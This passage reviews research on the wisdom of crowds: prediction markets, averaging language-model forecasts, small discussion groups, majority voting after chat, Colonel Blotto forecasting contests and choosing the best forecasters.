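In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. Traders who stake more money move the price further, so it is not a simple average of their opinions, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews research on election markets. These markets stay accurate even though many traders favour their own candidate, because marginal traders, who are ready to buy or sell at the current price, set that price. The review also cites a large forecasting tournament in which market prices were more accurate than the simple average of forecasters' probabilities.

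On Manifold, a site that uses play money, the match between prices and actual frequencies stops improving between 10 and 20 traders. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* sorts the site's markets by the amount traded instead and finds that the largest have Brier scores no better than the rest, and sometimes worse early on and at the halfway point. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, accuracy does rise with the amount traded. Brier scores are about 0.09 in markets with up to $10,000 of trades and 0.02 in those above $1 million. Like Dillon's table, neither comparison varies the crowd while holding the question fixed, and people may trade heavily on questions that interest them or whose answers have become obvious.

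The number of accounts may be the wrong thing to count. Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which traded about $13.76 billion on 98,906 events from 2023 to 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported their finding that roughly 3 per cent of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram presents this as a challenge to the usual explanation, the wisdom of crowds. The other 97 per cent may still matter indirectly, since informed traders need someone to trade against. *Crowds Believe in You* cites evidence that people who push a price away from the truth can make the market more accurate by attracting informed traders who profit from correcting them. But the formula for averages gives every judge equal weight, so it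 does not describe such a market.

### Repeated runs of one language model

Since 2024, researchers have built forecasting crowds from language models, the systems behind chatbots. The cheapest way is to ask one model the same question several times. Its answers vary because it generates words partly at random and, if it can search the web, may find different articles each time.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model search the news separately and each give a probability. Alur, Stadie and colleagues collected 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, then averaged random sets of 1 to 15. The Brier score fell sharply from one forecast to five and modestly from five to fifteen. On questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, a single forecast scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140, an improvement of 3.6 per cent.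 By the 1 − 1/N rule, the mean of an unlimited number would score about 0.1135.

Alur and colleagues call this averaging essential, partly because single runs are erratic. The score for a single run on the benchmark is 0.1182 in one of their tables and 0.1199 in another. Language models also tend to hedge towards 50 per cent, so Alur and colleagues pushed each averaged forecast away from the middle by multiplying the logarithm of its odds by a fixed 1.73, which turns a forecast of 70 per cent into 81 per cent. This correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about one and a half times the gain from averaging ten runs. Extra runs would not have removed the hedging, because it is a bias the runs share.

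How much it helps to ask a model the same question several times depends on the model. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict households' economic behaviour, compares one, two and sixteen answers per question. The table gives relative errors on its 18 numerical tasks.

| Model | 1 answer | 2 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.878 | 0.879 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.905 | 0.902 | – |
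| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.910 | 0.910 | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.007 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.304 | 1.272 | 1.223 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the task | 1.164 | 1.087 | 1.017 |

A second answer made almost no difference to the three commercial models. The small Qwen model with extra training improved by 6.6 per cent with two answers and 12.6 per cent with sixteen. The second answer therefore supplied about half of the gain, close to what the 1 − 1/N rule suggests, although that rule strictly applies only to squared error. Even with sixteen answers, the small model was worse than any commercial model answering once.

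*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports the same limit from a tournament in which models ranked business ventures before anyone knew how the ventures would perform. Averaging ten runs of a model improved its ranking by almost nothing on average. The paper explains this with the formula for the equivalent number of independent judges. If runs correlate at 0.9, a value the paper uses only as an illustration, ten runs are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Alur and colleagues may have gained more from repetition because each of their runs did its own research, so the runs differed in what they had read as well as in wording.

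### Crowds of different models

Models from different companies can make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. All three also overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias.

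Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reports between human forecasters, and concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with some noise. This comparison may exaggerate the contrast, because Spiro defines a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcome. If every event has an even chance of happening and two forecasters each say 40 or 60 per cent at random, independently of each other, their errors will still correlate at 0.96, because the outcome varies much more than their forecasts do. Economists' errors also include shared surprises, so the correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 that Diebold and colleagues found are a more suitable human comparison. The three models' errors were about as correlated as those of professional economists.

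The human community was more accurate on Spiro's questions, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. The models' scores, biases and correlations suggest that an average of all three would have scored about 0.15, and an average of unlimited similar models about 0.14. But crowd size alone does not explain the gap, because the models saw only the question and its background, while the volunteers could follow the news. Some of the models may also have known outcomes from their training data. When Spiro removed the 27 per cent of questions that looked suspicious, the models' scores worsened to between 0.212 and 0.248, and the community's to 0.100.

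Researchers have more recently studied which models to combine when the number of forecasts is limited. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave five models the same research notes on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament and tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them. The best team had two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, replacing Grok 4 with the best alternative lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, while replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts were the least like those of the others.

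Two features of the design weaken the result. Aitchison and colleagues allowed at most three forecasts per model, so no team of five could have drawn all its forecasts from one model, even if the evidence favored it. They also chose the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, which overstates its accuracy, and they gave no margins of uncertainty. They treat the ranking of contributions as dependable and the exact sizes as rough. The general idea agrees with the theory in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which derives a floor on the error of ensembles whose models make correlated mistakes and warns that adding another accurate model can even make the ensemble worse if it repeats the others' mistakes.

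The largest comparison is in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They sorted 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions, and tested whether two weaker forecasters could together match the strongest one in the group. They learned the weights for each pair from separate data. In 11 of the 16 groups, some weaker pair beat the strongest individual, and in all 16 some pair came within 5 per cent of the strongest individual's Brier score. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so the best pair may have done well partly by luck. Pools of more than two forecasters did not consistently do better, so for these models most of the available benefit seems to come from adding the second or third forecaster.

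Language-model crowds now forecast as well as some human crowds, but prediction markets have been harder to match. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) found no significant difference between a crowd of models and 925 human forecasters, but it used only 31 questions, too few to detect a modest gap. Alur and colleagues' system matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, on ForecastBench. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, trained several methods to combine models' forecasts and still found the models substantially less accurate than a market, even when he used the market's price from the date each model's training data ended.

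A crowd's forecast can improve on a market's when the two are combined, even if the crowd is less accurate than the market. On 1,610 market questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average with one third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* likewise found that showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast made them 17 to 28 per cent more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than letting the models revise their own.

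## Small groups that discuss before their answers are averaged

Averaging more people's separate answers cannot shrink a bias they share, but they might correct it if they talk and someone spots the mistake. However, people who have talked tend to give similar answers, so a group of five may contribute little more than one judgement. Several experiments show when the correction outweighs this loss of independent judgements.

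### One minute of talk in Buenos Aires

In September 2015 the neuroscientist Mariano Sigman ran an experiment from the stage of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, with 5,180 audience members taking part. Joaquin Navajas, Sigman and three colleagues describe it in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. Everyone first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five, each with a silent sixth person who wrote down the group's answers. The groups discussed four of the questions and had one minute to agree on each answer: the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup, the number of times the word "alegría" (joy) occurs in a well-known song, the sum of the numbers on a roulette wheel, and the price of a barrel of oil in 1970. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

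Of 946 possible groups, 280 handed in complete answers, and most of the analysis covers their 1,400 members. To combine questions with very different scales, Navajas and colleagues measured each answer's distance from the median in units of the typical distance from that median. They discarded answers more than 15 units from the median.

Averaging all 5,180 first answers gave an error 52 per cent smaller than that of a single person. But averaging the consensus estimates of four groups of five people gave an error 49.2 per cent smaller than averaging 1,400 first answers. One consensus estimate was no more accurate than the average of five first answers, and the average of two was no more accurate than that of ten, but the average of three was more accurate than that of fifteen. The main text plots these error curves without fitting a logarithm or any other function to them.

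Talking also improved people's own answers. Their second answers had errors 31 per cent smaller than their first. Answering twice without talking did not have this effect. On the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging second answers instead of first ones reduced the error by less than 3 per cent at every crowd size.

### Less bias within groups, more spread between them

The consensus estimates were less biased on average than the averages of each group's five first answers (p = 0.03). After the discussion, members' answers also moved towards their group's consensus, so answers within each group became more alike. The average answers of different groups, however, varied more than before. Social psychologists call this group polarization, the tendency of discussion to push a group beyond the average of its members' initial views.

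An invented example, with numbers close to those for the World Cup question, shows how lower bias and wider spread together affect error. If first answers are 40 goals too low on average and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 50, the expected squared error of the average of n first answers is 1,600 + 2,500/n. Suppose that talking halves the bias to 20 goals but gives the consensus estimates a variance of 2,100, compared with 500 for the average of five first answers. The expected squared error of the average of m consensus estimates is then 400 + 2,100/m.

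| People | Average of first answers | Average of consensus estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (one group) | 2,100 | 2,500 |
| 10 (two groups) | 1,850 | 1,450 |
| 20 (four groups) | 1,725 | 925 |
| 50 (ten groups) | 1,650 | 610 |
| No limit | 1,600 | 400 |

A single group does worse than the average of five separate answers, because its consensus can vary widely. The average of four groups does better than the average of any number of separate answers, whose error can never fall below 1,600, because the groups are less biased. In this calculation, the wider spread between groups only adds to the error, and averaging several groups reduces that effect, although Navajas and colleagues connect the spread with the idea that wise crowds need diverse opinions.

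After a discussion, members of the same group tend to give similar answers, so it is better to sample people from different groups. If the errors of five group members correlate at 0.8, their answers are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones. Taking each post-discussion answer from a different group, instead of taking whole groups, reduced the error by a further 26 per cent on average. The average of five such answers was more accurate than the average of all the pre-discussion answers in the auditorium, although 25 people had to talk to produce those five answers.

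The groups might have reached better answers simply by combining their first guesses in a clever way. Navajas and colleagues therefore applied seven rules to the five first answers in each group:

- the mean;
- the median;
- a "soft" median, which gives half the weight to the middle answer and a quarter to each of its neighbours;
- a mean that leaves out wildly different answers;
- a mean weighted by how confident each person was;
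- the answer of the most confident person;
- a mean weighted towards people who later changed their answers least.

Even with two of the rules tuned to perform as well as possible, the average of 100 real consensus estimates was more accurate than the average of 100 estimates from any of the rules.

They then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students in 20 groups of five, and asked the students how they had reached agreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students gave "we shared arguments and reasoned together" an average of 7.7, following whoever sounded most confident 6.3, and averaging the group's estimates about 4. The average of the estimates from four of these groups was again more accurate than the average of the 5,180 first answers from the auditorium.

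### What four trivia questions can show

The laboratory repeat shows that the effect does not depend on a festive audience, but the students answered the same questions. Both experiments used only trivia, as noted in a commentary published by Delaware Public Media. Two of the four questions also suit a group unusually well because members can work out the answers, which few practical questions allow. Anyone who remembers that a roulette wheel runs from 0 to 36 can add up the numbers, and a group can sing the song and count.

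The choice of the mean as the benchmark also matters. The table shows what the crowd's first answers gave with each method.

| Question | True answer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup goals | 145 | 108 | 81 |
| "Alegría" in the song | 21 | 27 | 21 |
| Roulette numbers | 666 | 706 | 400 |
| Oil price (US cents) | 180 | 6,445 | 150 |

The median was exactly right for the song and 30 cents off for the oil, while a few enormous guesses made the mean oil price far too high. On the other two questions, the mean was much closer than the median. The rule for discarding extreme answers would have removed any oil price above about 2,200 cents, so the consensus estimates were compared with a better mean than the one in the table. Navajas and colleagues did not compare them with the median of the whole crowd, because the median among their seven rules combines only the five answers in a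 group. The finding that four debates were more accurate than a crowd of any size therefore applies to a crowd whose answers are combined using the mean.

The p-values in the paper, some as small as 10⁻¹⁶², make the evidence look stronger than it is. Many of them come from comparing 1,000 random draws from the same 280 groups, so they depend on the number of draws. The number of questions limits the evidence more than the number of people does, because each question has one shared bias. Four questions therefore provide four observations of whether discussion reduces that bias. Supplementary graphs show less bias in the consensus estimates on all four, but if discussion made no difference, all four would still change in the same direction one time in eight.

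### Breaking a problem into parts

Navajas and Sigman later worked with Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues on *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (2025), which moved the experiment into online chatrooms and recorded what groups wrote. Groups of four had five minutes per question. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2026, as ScienceAlert reported, but the figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

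Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. They could drop the highest and lowest guesses and average the other two, which gives 350 metres. Or they could ignore their guesses and reason that the tower looks as tall as a building of 100 storeys, each about 3.5 metres high, which also gives 350. The true height is 324 metres. The second method is called Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for breaking a hard quantity into parts that are easier to guess.

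In the first of three studies, 500 people in 125 groups chose their own methods. The average error was 0.72 for their consensus estimates and 1.18 for the average of each group's first answers, in units like those of the Buenos Aires study. Ten raters scored each conversation for how much the members had combined their guesses and how much they had broken the problem down. Groups mostly did one or the other. Those that broke the problem down were more accurate, though they had been no more accurate before they talked. The correlation between breaking the problem down and error was only −0.20, so the method accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in error.

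In the second study, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told 30 groups to break the problem into parts and 30 others to share their guesses and combine them however they liked. The groups that broke the problem down made smaller errors, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.04). This is better evidence that the method itself helps, but the effect is modest. Every group received instructions, so the result could mean that the advice to break a problem down improves on what groups do naturally, or that the advice to combine guesses made the other groups worse.

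The third study tested whether the method needs a group at all. Eighty people worked in groups of four, and another eighty, given the same instructions, worked alone, typing their reasoning into an empty chat window. Answers improved more among people in groups, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, so extra thinking time cannot be the whole explanation for the benefit of talking. But group members also learned three other people's views, and combining four people's information would reduce error even without shared reasoning, so the study does not isolate the benefit of reasoning together. Averaging the lone workers' answers in fours would have given a fairer comparison, but the reported test compares each person's own improvement.

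Breaking a problem into parts could explain both changes in Buenos Aires. Averaging five guesses that are all too low gives another low guess, but multiplying the number of storeys by the height of each does not depend on those guesses, so it can avoid their shared bias. Different groups will also break the same problem down in different ways, which makes their errors vary more between groups. Navajas and colleagues did not record the conversations, so nobody can check whether the audience reasoned this way.

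Both papers discarded extreme answers before averaging. The chatroom study discarded answers more than 2.5 typical distances from the median, while the other paper's cutoff was 15. Such cutoffs can remove correct answers when most people are badly wrong. In Buenos Aires, the median guess for the number of lifts in the Empire State Building was 11, and the typical distance from it was 6. The stricter cutoff would discard every answer above 26, including the correct one, 73.

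### Whole rooms of people talking

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested discussion in much larger groups. Their participants were 1,958 visitors to science festivals in 11 French towns, who sat in 33 rooms of 22 to 212 people. Everyone worked on one problem alone for about five minutes, then discussed it with up to eight people in neighbouring seats. They wrote down an answer every minute throughout.

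Two of the problems had answers that anyone could prove to a neighbour. In one, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they cannot tell because they don't know whether Linda is married, but the answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at the unmarried John, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. The share of correct answers rose from 12 per cent before the discussion to 84 per cent after it. On the other problem, a version of a well-known puzzle about two prices, it rose from 41 to 91 per cent.

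On both problems, the share of people who answered correctly rose from below one half to above it, so a larger crowd would now make the majority more likely to be right, rather than less. The majority was right in 2 of 13 rooms before the discussion and in all 13 afterwards.

The other two problems with known answers came from the Buenos Aires experiment. When people estimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building, which is 73, the room's average moved slightly closer to the truth in all six rooms, and the average error of individuals fell from 55 to 48 lifts. For the World Cup question, the average error of individuals nearly halved, from 96 goals to 52, but the room's average improved in two rooms and got worse in two.

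Both patterns follow from the error formula. Nearly everyone guessed too few lifts, and discussion reduced the bias by moving the guesses upwards. On the World Cup question, people with extreme answers moved towards the middle, which made them more accurate individually but barely changed the room's average. In Buenos Aires, the consensus estimates on the same World Cup question were less biased than the first answers. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the requirement in Buenos Aires that each group settle on one number, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

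### Groups that forecast

Forecasting is a harder test because no one in the group can know the answer. The NOMIS Foundation's *Democratic Forecast* (2022) summarises an experiment by Dezecache and colleagues, in which small groups of untrained people who discussed a question predicted the future better than individuals did. Bahador Bahrami co-authored both this study and the one in Buenos Aires.

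Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan (2021), in *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*, compared one large group with several small ones. They asked 193 people to forecast eight political events. Participants made a first forecast, searched the web, revised their forecast, and then chatted in groups of about 5 or about 25. Each group agreed on a consensus forecast, and its members also gave final private ones. Discussion improved the forecasts, but the web search by itself did not. Individuals' errors were smallest for the consensus forecasts.

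Pescetelli and colleagues also varied how alike the group members were, using 29 traits such as age, education and political views. The table gives the average Brier scores of the final private forecasts, estimated from their statistical model, on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2. They took the median forecast in each group and then combined the medians of the small groups.

| | Similar people | Dissimilar people |
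|---|---|---|
| One group of about 25 | 0.160 | 0.091 |
| Several groups of about 5 | 0.070 | 0.101 |

Dividing similar people into small groups cut their score by more than half (lower is better), but dividing dissimilar people made it slightly worse. Pescetelli and colleagues describe the small groups as better, but this is true only of the similar people they used as their baseline. The other differences in the table are less certain, because neither the benefit of using dissimilar people nor its dependence on group size remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

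There was also only one large group of each kind, so the upper row of the table describes two conversations. One knowledgeable or stubborn person joining either of them could have changed the result. An earlier draft, *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*, lists all eight questions, and only one of the events happened, a large majority for the governing parties in Hungary's 2018 election. A group that drifts towards "no" for any reason will look skilful on the other seven. The researchers checked the first forecasts for such a tendency and found none, but they acknowledge that they can explain the later improvement only indirectly.

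Pescetelli and colleagues chose groups of five because five is the square root of 25. In Kao and Couzin's model, dividing a crowd into groups of that size loses the most information, but it can still improve accuracy when a large group shares a mistake. People with similar backgrounds who search the web may share mistakes. The more similar participants' traits were, the more alike their forecasts became after the search, though the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

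### When talking makes a vote less accurate

Discussion before a majority vote can lower accuracy on questions that most people would have got right. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, asked 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh to judge whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true or false. Half were claims by politicians that a fact-checking site had rated. The students voted in groups of five, which the researchers reshuffled for every statement. In some sessions the group could chat for up to three minutes before voting, and in the others they could not communicate. A statement counted as easy if more than 60 per cent of the students leaned towards the correct answer beforehand, and as hard if fewer than 40 per cent did. The table gives the share of correct votes and of correct group decisions.

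| Statements | One vote, no chat | Majority of five, no chat | One vote, after chat | Majority of five, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Medium | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Hard | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Chatting doubled the groups' accuracy on the hard statements and lowered it on the easy ones, although it made individual votes more accurate on both. By Condorcet's formula, five independent voters who are each right 77 per cent of the time reach a correct majority 92 per cent of the time, which is exactly how accurate the silent groups were on easy statements. After a chat, 65 to 70 per cent of groups voted unanimously, compared with 15 to 20 per cent of the silent groups. When everyone votes the same way, the majority is only as accurate as one person. On easy statements, the chat improved each vote by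 4 points, but the group lost the 15 points it would have gained from five independent votes. On hard statements, a majority of independent votes is less accurate than a single vote, so losing independence helped.

Burdea and Woon suggest instead that chatting spreads doubt, which would push groups towards guessing on every statement. That would lower accuracy on easy statements and raise it on hard ones. But it would also make individual votes on easy statements less accurate, when in fact they improved. Burdea and Woon acknowledge that doubt does not explain the results for medium statements, where many of the groups that chatted did better than chance.

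The effect varied greatly between statements. Chatting raised the groups' accuracy to 100 per cent on the false claim that the 1896 Olympics took place in Rome, and lowered it to zero on a senator's true claim that 90 per cent of Americans wanted stronger background checks for gun sales. Some chats contained no reasoning. In one, about the false claim that the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States had risen since 2007, four members wrote in turn that they thought the claim was true, and the conversation ended.

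Taking a majority vote among several groups restores some of the independence lost through discussion. Suppose five groups of five talk separately and each casts one vote. If every easy statement were equally easy, the five groups would be right 96 per cent of the time, while 25 people voting without discussion would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. If every hard statement were equally hard, the five groups would be right 39 per cent of the time and the 25 separate voters only 4 per cent. Discussion therefore lowers accuracy slightly on questions that most people get right and raises it much more on questions that most people get wrong. But when each group is right less than half the time, a majority vote among groups is still right less often than a single group.

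*Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* models the same trade-off mathematically. In this model, voting without discussion can fail in three ways. It counts evidence that many people share as if each of them had found it separately, it ignores that some voters have better evidence than others, and it misses conclusions that follow only when two people's evidence is combined. In Burdea and Woon's example of the last problem, one person knows that an animal swims and another that it flies, but neither fact alone suggests a duck. Successful discussion reduces all three failures. The model identifies four exceptions in which discussion makes the majority less accurate, always because it causes voters to count shared evidence even more heavily.

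### How many people should talk together

None of these experiments tested a range of discussion group sizes while keeping everything else the same. Groups of four or five produced the clearest gains, but most researchers tried no other size. The French rooms held up to 212 people, but nobody talked to more than eight neighbours. Pescetelli and colleagues compared only two sizes and found that the better one depended on who was in the group.

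The evidence is better on how many other people's estimates are worth showing to someone when there is no discussion. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, put 216 people into 18 groups of twelve and asked them 42 questions, such as the population of Tokyo or the number of marbles in a jar. After giving an estimate, each person saw 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 of the other members' estimates and could then revise their own. Some groups saw the full list, in ascending or random order, and others saw only the geometric mean and the number of estimates it was based on.

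Accuracy improved as people saw more estimates from others, then levelled off. Their tendency to follow the others stopped changing at about three to five estimates. Seeing the full list improved accuracy about as much as seeing only the average, although people moved their own estimates further towards the others' when they saw the average.

The gains level off early partly because people keep much of their own first answer. Jayles and colleagues describe a revised estimate as a weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, of the person's first estimate and the geometric mean of the estimates shown. Suppose someone gives 60 per cent of the weight to their own first estimate and 40 per cent to the others, and everybody's errors are unrelated and have a variance of 1. The variance of the revised estimate is then 0.36 + 0.16/k, where k is the number of estimates shown. It is 0.52 after seeing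 one estimate, 0.41 after three, 0.39 after five and 0.37 after eleven, and even an unlimited number would leave 0.36. Larger groups would help more if people moved further towards averages based on more estimates. The participants who saw averages did so, but only up to a point.

Exchanging estimates without giving reasons can also reduce a shared bias. In the experiment, people followed others' estimates more when those were higher than their own than when they were lower. This raises low answers more than it lowers high ones, so the group's estimates rise overall. That helps on questions where most people guess too low, as they usually do with large numbers, but it would increase the error on questions where they guess too high.

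## Choosing fewer forecasters: competition, skill and cost

A company that wants to predict its own sales may have only two or three employees who know enough to help. It cannot add many more, but it can choose how to reward their forecasts. Peeters and Wolk (2019), in *Elicitation of expectations using Colonel Blotto*, designed a contest for pairs of forecasters, and Peeters, Rao and Wolk (2021) tested whether it works better with three or four.

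### A contest for two, three or four people

In the Colonel Blotto game, two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields. In the forecasting version, the battlefields are the possible outcomes of an event. Each player spreads 100 units over them, and only the units on the outcome that occurs count. If one player put 30 units on that outcome and the other put 10, they split the prize three to one.

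Peeters and Wolk compared this sharing rule with a winner-takes-all rule and with a scoring rule based on Brier's, which pays each forecaster separately. When players knew the probabilities, the sharing rule produced the allocations closest to those probabilities. When players had to learn the probabilities, the three methods did about equally well.

In winner-takes-all contests, players in equilibrium (a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing alone) allocate partly at random. If a rival could predict a player's allocation, the rival could concede one outcome and narrowly outbid the player on the others. On an outcome with a 20 per cent chance, a player is equally likely to place any number of units from 0 to 40. The average allocation matches the probability, but a single allocation can be far from it.

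Under the sharing rule, a player does best by matching the probabilities. Suppose outcome A has a 60 per cent chance and B has a 40 per cent chance, and the rival puts 60 units on A and 40 on B. A player who does the same gets half the prize whichever outcome occurs. Putting 70 on A and 30 on B earns 49.5 per cent of the prize on average, and putting everything on A earns 37.5 per cent.

An extra unit pays off more often on a likely outcome. But if the other players have also put more units there, it buys a smaller slice of the prize. When everyone's units match the probabilities, these two effects cancel exactly, and nobody gains by moving a unit. In symbols, if n players each put 100p units on an outcome with probability p, one more unit there increases a player's expected share by about

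p × (n − 1)(100p) / (100np)² = (n − 1)/(100n²)

The p cancels, so a unit is worth the same on every outcome, whether there are two players or two hundred. Peeters, Rao and Wolk prove that this allocation is the only equilibrium if the players know the probabilities and know that the others do too. An organiser who doesn't know the probabilities could then work them out from the allocations.

### What 240 students did

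Peeters, Rao and Wolk used results from 240 students at Maastricht University, in groups of two, three or four that stayed together for twenty rounds. Half of the students knew the probabilities. Each half contained 24 pairs, 12 groups of three and 9 groups of four. The prize was 100 points per group member, so the average reward was the same at every group size.

In each round, a line on the screen started at zero and moved up or down at random until it reached 2.5 or −2.5, or had taken 100 steps. Ten of the eleven outcomes were ranges of stopping times. The eleventh, which had a 33 per cent chance, was that the line reached neither limit. Students placed their units, watched the line, and then saw how many units each member of their group had put on the outcome that occurred. Those who did not know the probabilities could learn about them from the lines, and after the last allocation they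 reported what they thought the probabilities were.

The researchers averaged each group's allocations and used the Hellinger distance to measure how far the result was from the true probabilities. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two distributions do not overlap. A group that put 12 units on the last outcome instead of 33, and spread the rest in the right proportions, would score 0.18.

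When students knew the probabilities, their groups improved for about three rounds and then levelled off. Larger groups were slightly closer to the truth, but the differences could have been due to chance (p = 0.187 or higher). When students did not know the probabilities, the groups were less accurate and kept improving through all twenty rounds. Pairs did worse than groups of three or four, which did not differ significantly from each other.

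Part of that gap arises because averaging four allocations cancels more individual error than averaging two. Peeters, Rao and Wolk corrected for this by comparing averages of equal numbers of allocations. They combined the 24 pairs at random into 12 sets of four students, averaged each set's allocations and compared the results with the real groups of four, repeating this 1,000 times. They also drew two members at random from each larger group and compared them with the real pairs. After the correction, pairs were still worse than groups of three but no longer significantly worse than groups of four. This is strange, because if facing more rivals improved people's allocations, groups of four should have benefited too.

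The researchers trace the remaining gap to a strategic error on the last outcome. Students put far fewer than 33 units on it, even when they knew its probability. Those who had to learn the probability underestimated it, and put fewer units on it than even their own estimates implied. In the last round, those in groups of three put an average of 12.1 units on it. Pairs put even fewer, although their reported beliefs were similar. When the researchers compared only the other ten outcomes, groups of three no longer did better than pairs.

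Rivals' mistakes don't justify holding back. If one rival puts only 12 units on the last outcome and spreads the rest correctly, a forecaster who knows the probabilities does best under the sharing rule by putting about 29 units on that outcome. Against two such rivals, the best amount is about 38.

Peeters, Rao and Wolk conclude that groups of this size are enough for the contest, and that the small gain from more players may not cover their cost. The evidence that size matters is weak. One student who put 80 units on the last outcome raised the average for groups of three from 10.2 to 12.1. The results for pairs came from the earlier study, and the sessions ran between 2014 and 2018, so pairs may have differed from larger groups in other ways. With only nine groups of four in each half, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The paper treats the three sizes as separate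 categories and does not fit a logarithm or any other curve. It has no data on groups of five or more.

### Better members or more members

The students in the contest all had access to the same information, but in many crowds some people know much more than others. An organiser with records of past forecasts could consult only the best forecasters. This raises the group's average skill but leaves fewer individual errors to cancel out.

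Suppose twenty judges estimate the weight of cattle. Their shared errors add 30 to the expected squared error, however many judges are averaged. Each judge also has private errors, with a variance of 40 for the five best judges and 100 for the other fifteen. The average of the best five has an expected squared error of 30 + 40/5 = 38. For all twenty, it is 30 + (5 × 40 + 15 × 100)/20² = 34.25, so adding the fifteen worse judges still lowers the expected error.

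The result changes if the weaker judges share a mistake. If those fifteen also guess 5 lb too high, the average of all twenty is 3.75 lb too high and its expected squared error rises to 48.3, while the best five stay at 38. Weaker judges do the most damage when they err in the same direction, because independent errors mostly cancel in a large crowd.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick, in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early draft of *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), tested selection on 40 sets of estimates from laboratory studies, with nearly 1,400 participants, and on economists' forecasts of six American indicators from 1969 to 2009. For each new question they ranked the judges by their accuracy on either the previous question or all previous questions, then averaged the estimates of the top 2 to 10. The table shows each method's error as a share of the average judge's error.

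| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's average | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best judge on the latest question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best judge on the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Top 2 to 10 on the latest question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Top 2 to 10 on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Relying on the single best judge was less accurate than averaging everyone in both kinds of data. A small group of good judges did about as well as the whole crowd or slightly better. Among the economists, the three who did best on the latest question were enough to beat the whole panel. With the laboratory estimates, no small group chosen by performance on the latest question beat the full average, and it took the seven judges with the best overall records to do so.

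Choosing forecasters improves only modestly on averaging the whole crowd. Averaging all the economists reduced the error of a typical one by 21 per cent, and choosing among them reduced it by about 25 per cent. The published paper extends the analysis to 90 data sets and favours crowds of about five. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Soll says that the ten economists with the best records over the previous five quarters beat the whole panel, and that adding more economists to the ten lowered accuracy.

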